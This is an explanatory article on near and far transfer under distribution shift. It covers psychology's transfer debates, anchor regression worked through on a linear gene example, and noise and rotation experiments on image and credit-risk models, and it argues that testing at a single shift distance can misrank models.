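# Near and Far Transfer under Distribution Shift: Why Testing at a Single Distance Can Misrepresent Generalisation

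## What near transfer, far transfer and distribution shift mean

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a machine-learning system learned from and the data on which people later test or use it. Most systems in use encounter some shift. A speech recogniser that learned from studio recordings is used in noisy kitchens, and a program that learned to read X-rays at one hospital gets images from another hospital's scanner. Accuracy tends to fall when this happens. People usually measure the drop by testing the system on one other dataset, which differs from the training data by a fixed amount. It is less clear what that one measurement implies about smaller and larger differences.

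Psychologists have asked since at least 1901 whether practice at one task makes a person better at another. They call this effect *near transfer* when the two tasks have much in common and *far transfer* when they have little. In machine learning, the same terms describe performance that carries over to data that is similar to the training data (near) or has little in common with it (far).

### A classifier at noon, dusk and night

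Suppose an engineer trains an image classifier on photographs of a street at noon. The classifier is a program that labels each picture as car, bicycle, pedestrian or empty road. Her photographs are a sample from the *source distribution*, which is the range of pictures the camera could have taken at that hour, each with its own probability. If she tests the classifier on other noon photographs, not used in training, the test is *in-distribution*. A test on photographs taken at dusk is *out-of-distribution*, because they come from a different *target distribution*.

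Let x be a picture and y its correct label. The source is a joint distribution P(x, y), the target is Q(x, y), and there is a shift whenever P ≠ Q. Because P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), the difference can lie in the pictures, P(x), or in the relation between pictures and labels, P(y | x). Dusk mostly changes the pictures, since a bicycle in dim light is still labelled a bicycle. Statisticians call this covariate shift. If the city decided to count electric scooters as bicycles, the pictures would stay the same but some of the labels would change.

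Going from day to night changes several things at once. There is less light and more camera noise, headlights appear, and the mix of labels changes because few people cycle late at night. It therefore helps to separate the *shift direction*, meaning what changes, from the *transfer distance*, meaning how far the target lies from the source along that direction by some stated measure. For light, the engineer could measure distance in photographic stops, each of which is a halving of the light. If noon light is 10,000 lux and dusk light is 10 lux, dusk lies about ten stops from the source, and a moonlit street without lamps, at 0.1 lux, lies about seventeen. But stops measure the light in the scene, and a camera that compensates with a longer exposure may produce dusk pictures that look almost like noon ones. Statistical measures that compare the pictures would then put dusk much closer.

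With a direction and a measure fixed, she can test at every stop from noon downwards and plot the results. Write Q_d for the target at distance d, with Q_0 = P, and f(x) for the label the classifier gives to picture x. The accuracy at distance d is

A(d) = probability that f(x) = y, for (x, y) drawn from Q_d.

The curve A(d) is the *transfer profile*. Near transfer is its left-hand end and far transfer its right-hand end. If the curve starts to drop steeply at some distance, that distance is the *breaking point*. A test at dusk alone gives only one point on the curve, A(10).

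### Where the distinction comes from

Around 1900 many educators believed that hard study of almost any subject, such as Latin, strengthened the mind in general. The American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested a modest version of this belief in 1901. In one experiment, people guessed the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres and learned the true area after each guess. They became much better at this, but improved less on other areas, which they guessed before and after the training without being told the answers. All but one of the participants improved more on shapes like the ones they had practised than on different shapes.

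They argued that practice on one task affects performance on another only through *identical elements*, components that both tasks contain. For example, someone who remembers what a 49-square-centimetre rectangle looks like can use that memory to judge the area of a triangle, and someone who has noticed that they guess too low can correct for it with any shape.

Thorndike and Woodworth also found that the benefit of training shrank as the test material became less like the training material. They concluded that it must disappear at some point and, because it shrank quickly at first, that this point was probably nearer than people had supposed. This is a claim about a whole transfer profile, but they had deliberately tested only closely related tasks, so its last step extrapolates from the near end to the far end. Their own records are a reason to be careful with such extrapolation, because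 they show that skill could differ a good deal between very similar tasks. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for areas of 41 square centimetres and only 3.1 for areas of 42. Jumps like this turned up repeatedly, and in four of the six series they examined, the two psychologists ruled out chance as the cause.

A century later psychologists were still arguing about whether far transfer happens at all. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, put the deadlock down to the word "far", which different researchers had used for different things. They split it into nine dimensions. Three concern the content that transfers:

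- the kind of skill learned, from a fixed routine to a general principle
- the change in performance that counts as success, such as speed or accuracy
- the demands on memory, for example whether the person has to recall the skill unprompted

The other six concern context: the field of knowledge, the physical setting, the time that has passed, the purpose of the activity, whether people work alone or together, and the modality (writing, speech, work with the hands). A pupil who learns a rule in a mathematics lesson and uses it in physics an hour later, in the same room, has transferred it some distance in field of knowledge but almost none in time or place. A pupil who uses it in a mathematics examination two years later has done roughly the reverse. Neither has obviously transferred the rule further, and Barnett and Ceci concluded that estimating a single effect size for far transfer is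 misguided. The same problem arises for the classifier when the engineer adds fog. A foggy noon and a clear night both differ from a clear noon, but we can't tell which is further from it by counting stops of light.

### What the evidence on human training shows

Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, take a different view of averaging, at least for programmes that try to raise general mental ability through working-memory exercises, video games, music, chess or "exergames", which combine games with physical activity. Their main evidence is a second-order meta-analysis by Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, which combined 14 meta-analyses with 332 samples, 1,555 effect sizes and 21,968 participants. The outcome was how much more the trained group improved than a control group, in standard deviations.

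Both near and far transfer could be estimated for working-memory training. Other memory tasks counted as near transfer, and tests of abilities such as reasoning, language and processing speed counted as far transfer.

| Studies and correction | Near transfer | Far transfer |
|---|---|---|
| All control groups, uncorrected | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| All control groups, corrected for publication bias | 0.21 | 0.04 |
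| Active control groups only, uncorrected | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Active control groups only, corrected for publication bias | 0.19 | 0.01 |

An active control group does some other demanding activity, so its members also expect to improve, and comparing against them removes most of the placebo effect. Publication bias is the tendency of journals to print positive results. After correction for both placebo effects and publication bias, about two thirds of the near-transfer effect remains and the far-transfer effect disappears. When the other programmes are included, the far-transfer effect also falls to zero, from 0.12 before the corrections. The near-transfer result comes only from working-memory training, because studies of chess, music and games seldom measured near transfer.

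Near transfer varied with who was training: in the strictest analysis, the effect was 0.49 for typically developing children and 0.14 for adults. Far transfer did not vary between populations or programmes once Sala and colleagues had allowed for sampling error. Gobet and Sala use this against researchers who refuse to average over different kinds of training, since a single number describes the true effects well if they don't vary.

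I think that is a fair answer within the range of the data, but the range is narrower than the word "far" suggests.

The studies in the pool used cognitive or academic tests given straight after training, so they hardly vary in elapsed time or the purpose of the activity, two of Barnett and Ceci's dimensions.

One long trial, ACTIVE, addresses that gap. NIH's *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* reports that older adults in 1999 trained their memory, reasoning or visual processing speed twice a week for five to six weeks, and half of them were later randomly assigned to further sessions. Researchers followed 2,021 participants through US Medicare records up to 2019. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence Up To 20 Years* (2026) reports that people who had done both the speed training and the follow-up sessions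 were less likely to receive a dementia diagnosis, and that no other subgroup showed a delay. Fewer diagnoses two decades after a few weeks of exercises on a screen would be very far transfer. But this result comes from one subgroup among several, and a diagnosis is a different kind of outcome from a test score, so the near-zero average for cognitive tests still stands.

### Who decides what counts as near

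Gobet and Sala consider near and far transfer fairly easy to tell apart in most cases. Their example is the n-back task, in which a person watches a sequence and says whether the current item matches the one n steps earlier. Going from 2-back to 3-back is near transfer, and going from 2-back to an IQ test is far transfer.

Intermediate cases are hard to classify. Masurovsky (2020), in *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies*, knew of no official method for separating near from far transfer, and used a rule of thumb under which a comprehensive test of working memory counts as far transfer. Sala and colleagues classed memory tasks as near transfer when the training was working-memory training, so the same result could go in either column of the table above. Fransen (2024), in *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer*, uses both context and behaviour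 to classify transfer. Athletes who study match videos show near transfer if they then do better in similar video sessions, and far transfer if they play better on the field. This scheme has no name for cases where the behaviour is the same and only the context changes.

*Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a review of training for people with mild cognitive impairment, is the most careful recent attempt to separate near from far transfer. It classifies each test by its relation to the training, so a memory test measures near transfer after memory training and far transfer after training in something else. Two reviewers coded the tests independently, but the team did not keep the original coding sheets in a form that would let anyone calculate how often the reviewers agreed. The estimates were too uncertain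 to show which kind of transfer was larger. The immediate effect was 0.14 for near transfer (95% confidence interval −0.23 to 0.50) and 0.23 for far transfer (−0.35 to 0.81). Removing one influential trial reduced the far estimate to zero.

The engineer with her light meter can at least say how many stops separate two tests. But even a perfect classification into near and far would give her only two points on a curve, and she wouldn't know where between them performance drops.

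### Transfer, adaptation and detection

Psychologists and engineers also measure transfer differently. In a training study, transfer is a gain over people who did not train, so someone whose chess lessons have no effect on their algebra shows no transfer but can still do algebra as well as before. Engineers normally report accuracy on the target distribution without comparing it with an untrained model's, and a classifier that transfers nothing to night photographs can only guess.

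Her result also depends on whether the classifier may learn anything more before the test. So far, it has gone from noon to night without further training. She could instead train it a little further on some labelled night photographs first, but that would be a different experiment. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, allows for such training by defining transferability as performance on the target as a function of an *adaptation budget*. The budget has two parts, the number of examples from the target and the number of decisions a human has to make, such as choosing a learning rate. An adapted system's accuracy means little without this budget. Ninety per cent at night after twenty photographs and no human tuning is a different achievement from ninety per cent after twenty thousand photographs and a week of an engineer's time. Adaptation also reduces the distance between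 the training data and the test data, because the system has now trained on night photographs.

Research on whether a system can detect unfamiliar inputs uses the terms "near-OOD" and "far-OOD", where OOD stands for out-of-distribution, but this problem has little to do with transfer. If the street classifier is shown a horse, none of its four labels is right, so it should flag the input as unfamiliar. A horse on the road would typically be a near-OOD input and a page of sheet music a far-OOD one. In a transfer problem, such as recognising a bicycle at night, a correct label exists and the engineer wants the classifier to find it. Sheet music is easier to flag than a horse because it is so unlike anything in the training data, whereas greater distance usually makes transfer harder, so a good far-OOD score is not evidence of good far transfer.

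### The claim about fixed distances

Kriuk recommends testing over a range of distances, from small shifts to major ones. Some systems transfer well under small shifts but badly under large ones, while others decline smoothly as the shift grows. Kriuk writes that this difference "is obscured by any evaluation that fixes the distance". Kriuk is discussing systems that adapt, but the point applies equally to a classifier that stops learning after training.

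Two such classifiers could be equally accurate at dusk after declining in different ways. The first loses a little accuracy with each stop of light lost, while the second keeps its noon accuracy almost until dusk and then declines fast. The second is therefore more accurate in the late afternoon, but the first is more accurate at night. This change of order is called a *ranking reversal*, and someone choosing a classifier for a night-time camera by its dusk score would have no warning of it.

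Kriuk argues the point without measurements, and it could be wrong in practice. If the profiles of real systems all had much the same shape, accuracy at dusk would predict accuracy at every other hour, and the extra tests would be unnecessary.

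## What a score at one distance leaves undetermined: a worked example

*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) describes a statistical model with one input, one output and one hidden cause, which is simple enough to work out whole transfer profiles by hand. The profiles differ greatly in shape. Four sensible ways of fitting a straight line to the same data give four different predictors, and each beats the other three at some distance.

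### A hidden cause and a shifted input

Suppose a biologist wants to predict the activity Y of one gene from the activity X of another. A third gene, with activity H, regulates both, but she has no measurements of it. Statisticians call such a variable a *hidden confounder*. Her data come from two equally large batches of experiments. Something about the laboratory raised X by one unit in one batch and lowered it by one unit in the other, and she records the batch as A = +1 or A = −1. The source distribution is then

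X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

where H and the two noise terms are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1.

If someone raises X by one unit and changes nothing else, Y rises by one unit, so the causal effect of X on Y is 1. But when X is high, H is probably high too, and a high H also adds to Y. A predictor that uses this correlation between X and H needs a slope above 1, and it will be wrong whenever something other than H has raised X.

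That is what happens in the target distribution. The batches are gone, and an outside force raises X by a fixed amount t:

X = t + H + noise

The equation for Y stays the same. The shift direction is "X pushed from outside" and t is the transfer distance. Pushing X also changes the relation between X and Y in the data, because a given value of X now indicates a lower H than before, and so a lower Y. The shift is therefore not a covariate shift, even though only X has been pushed.

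Now take any predictor of the form b·X. Its mistake on a single observation is

Y − bX = (1 − b)t + (3 − b)H + (1 − b)·(noise in X) + (noise in Y).

The 3 is there because H reaches Y twice, with weight 2 directly and weight 1 through X. The random terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so the mean squared error is just the sum of the squared coefficients:

error at distance t = (1 − b)²t² + (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1.

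Only the t² term depends on the shift. It is zero when b = 1, and it grows faster with t the further b is from 1. The rest of the formula is smallest at b = 2. A slope of 2 is therefore best without a shift, but only a slope of 1 keeps the error the same however far X is shifted.

### Four predictors from the same data

The biologist has several standard ways to choose b.

*Partialling out* removes the batch effect by subtracting each batch's average from X and Y. Fitting a line to what is left gives b = 2. *Ordinary least squares* ignores the batches and minimises the average squared error on the pooled data, which gives b = 5/3. The *instrumental-variable* method uses only the difference between the batches. Average X and average Y both differ by two units between batches, so b = 1. This is the causal effect, because H has the same average in both batches and so doesn't distort the comparison.

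*Anchor regression* splits the predictor's squared error into two parts, one from the average error in each batch and one from the scatter around that average. It multiplies the batch part by a number γ, then minimises the sum. The anchor, A, can be any outside variable that makes the training data heterogeneous, such as a hospital, a laboratory or a date. In this model the slope is b = 1 + 2/(γ + 2), so γ = 5 gives 9/7. The other three methods are special cases. Partialling out is γ = 0, least squares is γ = 1, and the slope approaches the causal one as γ goes to infinity.

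Rothenhäusler and colleagues plot the four profiles. The numbers below come from putting four distances into their equations. The lowest error at each distance is in bold.

| Predictor | Slope | Error at distance t | t = 0.5 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partialling out | 2 | 3 + t² | **3.25** | 4.00 | 7.00 | 19.00 |
| Least squares | 5/3 | 3.22 + 0.444t² | 3.33 | **3.67** | 5.00 | 10.33 |
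| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 9/7 | 4.02 + 0.082t² | 4.04 | 4.10 | **4.35** | 5.33 |
| Causal (instrumental variable) | 1 | 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | **5.00** |

Partialling out is the best of the four methods up to a distance of about 0.63, least squares from there to 1.48, anchor regression from there to 3.46, and the causal predictor beyond that. The slopes are the ones each method would reach with unlimited data, so small samples and overfitting in the usual sense don't explain these changes in ranking.

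In the table, the source is at t = 1, not t = 0. Its two batches are at +1 and −1, and the sign of t doesn't affect the error, so the column for t = 1 also gives the in-distribution error. Least squares necessarily has the lowest error in that column, because its slope is the one that minimises in-distribution error. A target at t = 0.5 is closer to the middle of the source than either batch is, and every predictor except the causal one does slightly better on it than on the source.

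### How γ sets the range of protection

In their main theorem, Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for any predictor, the penalised error that anchor regression computes on the *source* equals the predictor's worst error over a certain set of shifts. The multiplier γ determines the size of this set. In the gene example, the set contains every push on X up to √γ in either direction.

We can check this directly in the example. Within a batch, the scatter of the mistakes contributes (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1. The average mistake in a batch is ±(1 − b), which contributes (1 − b)², and anchor regression multiplies this by γ. The total is the earlier error formula with γ in place of t², so the biologist can minimise her error at distance √γ without any observations from that distance. She can do this because she has already seen the effect of a push on X in the two batches, and in a linear model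 that effect grows in proportion to the push.

With γ = 5 she is protected up to a distance of about 2.24. At that distance anchor regression has an error of 4.43, compared with 5.00 for the causal predictor, 5.44 for least squares and 8.00 for partialling out. But its error on the source is 4.10, about 12% higher than the 3.67 for least squares. A larger γ flattens the error profile further and raises the error near the source, until the error is 5 at every distance.

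By the same formula, the best possible slope at any distance t ≥ 0 is 1 + 2/(t² + 2), which takes a different value for every t. Which slope between 1 and 2 is best therefore depends entirely on the distance chosen for the test.

Real data show a milder version of this. Rothenhäusler and colleagues used 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012, and predicted rentals from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed. Each calendar day was a level of the anchor. They split the two years into five consecutive blocks and tested on each block in turn after training on the other four. They had no measure of how far each test day lay from the source, so they looked at the spread of daily errors, reasoning that strongly shifted days end up among the worst. A γ of about 0.35 minimised the 5% quantile of daily error, while a γ of about 2 minimised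 the 90% quantile, making it 10% lower than with least squares. They picked these values on the same held-out days that they scored, so the 10% probably overstates the improvement a little. The theory also fits only loosely, since for normally distributed data it gives γ of about 0.004 and 2.7 for these two quantiles. Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise choosing γ by cross-validation instead.

Protecting against large shifts can reduce accuracy more when those shifts are rare. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, gives an example with two inputs. In 90% of the training data, the shift is one unit along the first input, and in the other 10% it is three units along the second. Anchor regression depends only on the average squared shift, which is 0.9 in both directions (0.9 × 1² and 0.1 × 3²). Covering the rare shifts requires γ = 10, which also protects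 against shifts of three units along the first input, where the training data never shifted by more than one. This reduces accuracy on the common cases for no benefit. Londschien replaces the average over all environments with an average over the worst fraction α of them, known in finance as conditional value at risk, or CVaR. With α = 0.1, γ = 1 is enough to cover the rare shifts.

Some predictors are better than others at both distances, so their ranking does not reverse. In Londschien's example, a suitable choice of α and γ can lower the error on both common and rare shifts compared with ordinary anchor regression. The four predictors in the table change rank because each is the best possible straight line for its own distance. A less efficient method could have higher error at every distance.

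### Pushing the hidden cause instead

The causal predictor has the flattest profile in the table, but all the shifts so far acted on X, so this doesn't show that it is robust to other shifts. Suppose that the outside force instead raises H by t. X then rises by t, and Y rises by 3t, of which 2t comes directly from H and t comes through X. A predictor needs a slope of 3 to track this change, and the causal predictor's slope of 1 is further from 3 than any other slope in the table.

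For the four predictors exactly as the biologist fitted them, the error is now

(3 − b)²(t² + 1) + (1 − b)² + 1.

The error at distance t is 5 + 4t² for the causal predictor and 3 + t² for partialling out. At t = 2 these errors are 21 and 7, compared with 10.3 for least squares and 15.8 for anchor regression. The order is the same at every distance, and the causal predictor, which has the most protection against pushes on X, always has the largest error.

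Rothenhäusler and colleagues include a shift in H as their second example, and the causal predictor again does worse than the other three at every size of shift. But anchor regression does much better in their version. It is slightly worse than partialling out and least squares for small shifts and better for medium and large ones, and its error grows only slowly.

Both results can be right because, by the theorem, anchor regression protects only against shifts in directions in which the anchor moved the training data. In the gene example, the batches differed in X. If they differ in H instead, the same procedure gives slopes of 2 (partialling out), 7/3 (least squares) and 19/7 (anchor regression with γ = 5). The three error formulas are the same as in the table, except that t is now a shift in H. So making the predictor safer means lowering the slope towards 1 if the batches differ in X,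 but raising it towards 3 if they differ in H. A biologist who looks only at X and Y in the pooled data can't tell which correction she needs.

The causal predictor is not always the best one under the largest shifts. It is in *Anchor regression* because in the first example A acts on Y only through X. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) treats a case in which A also affects Y directly. There the causal slope is best when A does not vary, and a different slope becomes best as the variation in A grows without limit.

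Shifts in hidden causes may be common. *When Shift Happens* (2025) points out that real datasets often lack relevant variables because of privacy rules, measurement error or limits on what anyone could collect. In the accompanying slides, *When Shifts Happen*, Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues observe that predictors that use many variables tend to do better on new distributions than predictors restricted to causal variables, and they attribute this to shifts in hidden confounders.

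### Three mistakes that a single test invites

The most obvious mistake is to expect the same *level* of error elsewhere. Partialling out has an error of 4.00 on the source and 19.00 at t = 4, and the second figure can't be predicted from the first. The causal predictor has an error of 5.00 in both places. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (Bühlmann and Ćevid, 2020) describes a real case from the statistician Bradley Efron, who trained a predictor on the first part of a dataset and tested it on the last part. The error rate was very different from the average over many random splits of the same data, and Efron asked, "Were the test sets really a good test?" The later observations seem to have come from a different distribution.

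Testing at one distance can also lead people to rank predictors wrongly. At t = 2, least squares and the causal predictor both have an error of exactly 5, so someone who tested only there would call them equally good and might choose on cost or convenience. But least squares has a lower error on the source (3.67 against 5.00) and a higher error at t = 4 (10.33 against 5.00). More test data at t = 2 would only confirm the tie more precisely.

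The third mistake is to misjudge why a system does well or badly, which can happen even when the score is accurate. In the tie, the causal predictor's error of 5 consists of 4 from the hidden cause, 1 from the noise in Y, and nothing from the shift. For least squares, the shift and the hidden cause contribute 1.78 each, and the two noise terms contribute 1.44. Protection against pushes on X would therefore improve the least-squares predictor at this distance (anchor regression reduces the error to 4.35) but could not help the causal one. We can't tell from the score of 5 alone which remedy will work.

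Success is just as easy to misread. Partialling out performs best at t = 0.5 because X is a good clue to H at that distance, even though its slope is twice the true effect of X on Y. The causal predictor performs best at t = 4 and has the correct slope, but it does not hold up under all large shifts, as a push on H shows.

### Where the linear model stops

Predictors are unusually easy to test in the gene example. Every profile has the form c + kt², so a biologist who believed the model could work out c and k from two accurate tests at different known distances, and then calculate the error at every other distance in that direction. Two profiles can also cross at most once as t grows.

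Other systems have no such formula. In the linear model the error rises smoothly from the start, whereas a neural network can stay accurate over a range of shifts and then fail suddenly. The linear model also has a single number t that measures the shift exactly. Its squared error can grow without limit, but a classifier's accuracy levels off once it is only guessing, so two classifiers that fail in different ways may look alike again far from the source.

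Even a small departure from the assumptions changes the results. Londschien fits straight lines to data in which Y depends on the cube of X, with shifts between 0 and 4. Changing γ still lowers error at one end of that range while raising it at the other. But reducing α lowers error at both ends, up to a point, so part of the extra error that seemed necessary for protection came from averaging over the wrong environments.

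Rothenhäusler and colleagues expected nonlinear predictors to behave similarly, but could not describe the set of shifts they protect against as neatly as in the linear case. Seven years later, Londschien still notes that the guarantee needs a separate analysis for nonlinear predictors. The experiments are nevertheless encouraging. Londschien trained linear models, boosted decision trees and a small neural network to predict New York taxi fares from July 2019 trips, about six million after filtering, and tested them on 202,790 trips from April 2020, when the pandemic had changed the city's traffic. For all three kinds of model, lowering α and γ together reduced the error in the worst tenth of pickup zones while the average error stayed about the same, so comparing averages alone would have missed the improvement.

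## Why systems with similar scores degrade differently

Researchers have no formula for neural networks like the one for the gene predictors, so they have to measure transfer profiles point by point. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) measured them for several hundred image classifiers. Most of these networks are tiny by current standards, but their small size let the team train many versions that differed only in training method, settings and random starting point. The team could also control the shift exactly.

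### Ten levels of noise on handwritten digits

Li and colleagues started from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in which every pixel has a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). They added random noise to each pixel and clipped the results to that range. The standard deviation of the noise, which serves as the transfer distance, rises in equal steps from 0.08 at level 1 to 0.8 at level 10. Level 0 contains the clean images.

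The classifiers were trained only on levels 0 and 1. Some used ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the training images. The others used one of more than 20 algorithms for *domain generalisation*, which are designed to use the differences between several training sets to prepare a network for data unlike any of them. Four of these algorithms appear in the table below. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. CAD discourages internal features that reveal which training set an image came from. VREx penalises unequal error across the training sets, and spectral decoupling penalises very large output scores.

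Each algorithm had 20 runs. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, of the three runs that did best at level 4, both at that level and one and two levels further on. The small network has four layers and 0.37 million parameters, and ResNet-50, a standard image network, has about 25 million. Guessing would give about 10%.

| Training method | Small network, level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | ResNet-50, level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
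|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 | 85.4 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 | 78.8 | 50.6 | 30.5 |
| VREx | 90.1 | 74.3 | 53.4 | 64.6 | 32.1 | 17.4 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.7 | 57.7 | 35.7 | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |

Between levels 4 and 5, the noise grows only from 0.32 to 0.40, but the small network loses 30 points with ordinary training and 9 with Mixup. CAD is about one point ahead of Mixup at level 4, but Mixup leads by 5 points at level 5 and by 11 at level 6. In ResNet-50, ordinary training and spectral decoupling are 0.4 points apart at level 4 and 22 points apart at level 6. The size of that last gap is uncertain because the three runs with ordinary training differ widely at level 6 (standard deviation about 15 points). Testing only at level 4 would still have shown almost no difference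 between CAD and Mixup, or between ordinary training and spectral decoupling.

Which algorithm does better also depends on the network. Mixup beats ordinary training by 15 points at level 4 and 43 at level 6 in the small network, but loses to it by 12 and 28 points in ResNet-50. VREx does well in the small network but comes last in ResNet-50.

Part of each drop comes from how Li and colleagues picked the runs, since a run chosen for its level-4 score is likely to score better at that level than at others. But they picked runs the same way for every algorithm, so this can't easily explain why one loses 9 points and another 30. A developer with only one test set would also pick runs this way. When Li and colleagues picked the best runs at each level from the whole pool, the best runs under mild noise were often much worse than other runs under strong noise. They found the same with photographs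 they had darkened and made grainy to imitate low light. Training on more noise levels narrowed the differences, but only slowly.

### Features that noise destroys

A rough calculation shows how two networks can read clean digits equally well but differ in accuracy once noise is added. Suppose one network detects a pen stroke at a given spot by checking whether a single pixel is brighter than 0.5. Noise with standard deviation σ reverses the answer with probability Φ(−0.5/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This happens about twice in ten billion cases at level 1, in 2% of cases at level 3, 6% at level 4, 11% at level 5 and 27% at level 10. Suppose a second network averages nine pixels that all belong to the stroke or all to the background. Noise in the average is only a third as large, so even at level 10 this network is wrong only about 3% of the time.

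Both rules are almost perfect on the training data, which stop at level 1. Nothing in those data favours the second rule over the first, and a network can learn either.

Li and colleagues looked for such a difference with GradCAM, a method that highlights the regions of an image that most influenced a network's answer. They compared a network trained in the ordinary way, the worst method at level 10, with one trained with CAD, the best. Both were highly accurate on clean digits, but the first relied on small local details and the second more on the digit's overall shape. They argue that ordinary training picks the most predictive features, robust or not, and that in this case those features are local. The network reaches its breaking point when noise has made them useless.

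This fits the calculation, but the evidence is weak. The GradCAM images cover a few random digits and one network per method. They show which parts of an image a network used, not what would happen without those parts. CAD also has no advantage over ordinary training in ResNet-50, so if a preference for overall shape is the cause, CAD does not always produce it.

A more direct test is to vary how much of the image the noise covers. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) reports such a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, using a classifier that continued to adapt to unlabelled test images after training. The noise had ten levels of severity and was confined to a region of chosen size. Performance collapsed as the noise grew more severe when the region was large, but stayed almost constant across all ten levels when it was small, presumably because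 the rest of the picture was enough to identify the object.

Blur can do similar damage. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites work by Geirhos and colleagues, who found that image networks tend to rely on texture. Blur removes fine detail, so it is especially damaging to these networks.

### What the training data covered

Li and colleagues tested whether a network trained on far more pictures copes better with all of these shifts. They used CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on a very large collection of captioned images, and applied *linear probing*, which leaves the network unchanged and trains only a linear classifier on its output. For comparison, they trained networks of the same design from scratch. They trained both kinds of classifier on clean digits only.

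The classifiers were equally accurate on clean digits. At the first noise level, the CLIP version of ResNet-50 was more than 40 points behind, and the gap kept growing up to moderate levels. A second CLIP network with a different design did only slightly better. Under rotation, the CLIP classifiers were slightly worse than the others at small and moderate angles but much better at large ones.

Li and colleagues suggest that this kind of pixel noise is very rare in CLIP's training images, whereas rotation is a more common kind of shift. This is plausible, but they did not count noisy or rotated images in the training data. Linear probing itself may also make a classifier fragile, but the same method did well under strong rotation, so this can't fully explain the result.

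They also compared CLIP with networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, on the task of telling 15 bird species apart. The ImageNet networks held up better than CLIP against both noise and low resolution, and their lead grew from a small margin as the shift increased. But ImageNet includes those 15 species, so its networks had already been trained to recognise them.

In some cases, adding level 1 images to the linear probe's training data made the probe much more robust. Only the probe had changed, so the network's output must already have contained features that survive noise, and the original probe had given too much weight to other features. A developer who sees a pre-trained model fail under a mild shift therefore can't conclude that the model lacks the necessary features.

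### Beyond the range of the training data

A model's design also largely determines its output for inputs larger than any in its training data. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (Tan, 2026) compared models that estimate risk from a sequence of 24 exposures, such as how much of a credit limit a customer uses each month. Most of the models were *monotone*, meaning that a higher exposure can never lower the risk score. Lenders value this property because they have to explain their decisions.

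Tan used synthetic data and, after training, multiplied every exposure in the test set by up to eight without changing the labels. The table shows AUC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | Monotone | No shift | Exposures × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made features with a neural network | yes | 0.851 | 0.848 |
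| Five simple summaries (sum, mean, maximum, minimum, last value) with a neural network | yes | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| Recurrent network that learns its own features | yes | 0.854 | 0.815 |
| LSTM, a common recurrent network | no | 0.853 | 0.800 |
| Hand-made features with boosted decision trees | yes | 0.852 | 0.784 to 0.790 |
| Plain recurrent network | no | 0.852 | 0.736 |

Without a shift, the scores in five of the six rows are within 0.003 of each other. At the largest shift, the scores in those five rows range from 0.736 to 0.848, and the model that did worst on the source ranks second.

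The monotonicity constraint seems to help the recurrent networks. The monotone network lost 0.039, compared with 0.054 for the LSTM and 0.116 for the plain network. The two unconstrained networks sometimes lowered the score when an exposure rose, mostly on inputs far from the training data.

But the decision trees are also monotone, and they lose more than the LSTM. A tree divides its inputs at thresholds fixed during training, and its output stops changing above the highest threshold. When exposures were eight times their normal size, 24% to 29% of test sequences received the maximum score, so the trees could not rank them against each other. The monotone recurrent network has a milder version of this problem because its learned transformations flatten out for large inputs. Hand-made features such as averages become eight times larger, which leaves their order intact.

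This protection depends on the shift direction, and the five-summary model loses its flat profile when a shift moves some sequences but not others. When Tan tripled the exposures in a random half of the sequences, the AUC of the five-summary model, the monotone recurrent network and both unconstrained networks fell to between 0.767 and 0.775. A low-risk sequence with tripled exposures can overtake an unchanged high-risk one, and a monotone model cannot reverse this. By contrast, the five-summary model stayed almost flat, within 0.003, when Tan amplified only the higher exposures across the whole test set.

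### Training at the far end

If performance under mild noise is a poor guide to performance under strong noise, a developer might train on the strongest shift available and expect milder shifts to be easy. Li and colleagues tried this by training networks on clean images and images from one distant shift level.

Networks trained on digits with strong noise were also more robust to milder noise. In contrast, networks trained on both upright digits and digits rotated by 80 degrees did well at 80 degrees but could do worse at small angles than networks trained only on upright digits. For low-light photographs, training on level 5 protected against milder levels, but training on level 10 made performance under milder shifts significantly worse and even reduced accuracy on the clean photographs. Domain-generalisation algorithms helped somewhat with rotation and very little with noise or low light.

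One likely reason is that a cue that survives strong noise also survives weak noise, so learning to use it helps at every level in between. Rotation moves a digit's strokes without removing any. A network can learn upright digits and digits at 80 degrees as two separate sets of shapes without learning anything about 30 degrees. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their design also complicates the comparison slightly, because they divided a fixed number of digits between the training sets, so a network trained on two angles saw only half as many upright digits.

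The result depends partly on where we measure distance from. For a network trained on digits rotated by 0 and 80 degrees, a digit at 40 degrees is 40 degrees from the nearest training data, the farthest possible between those two angles. If we plot accuracy against rotation from upright, it dips in the middle and recovers towards 80 degrees.

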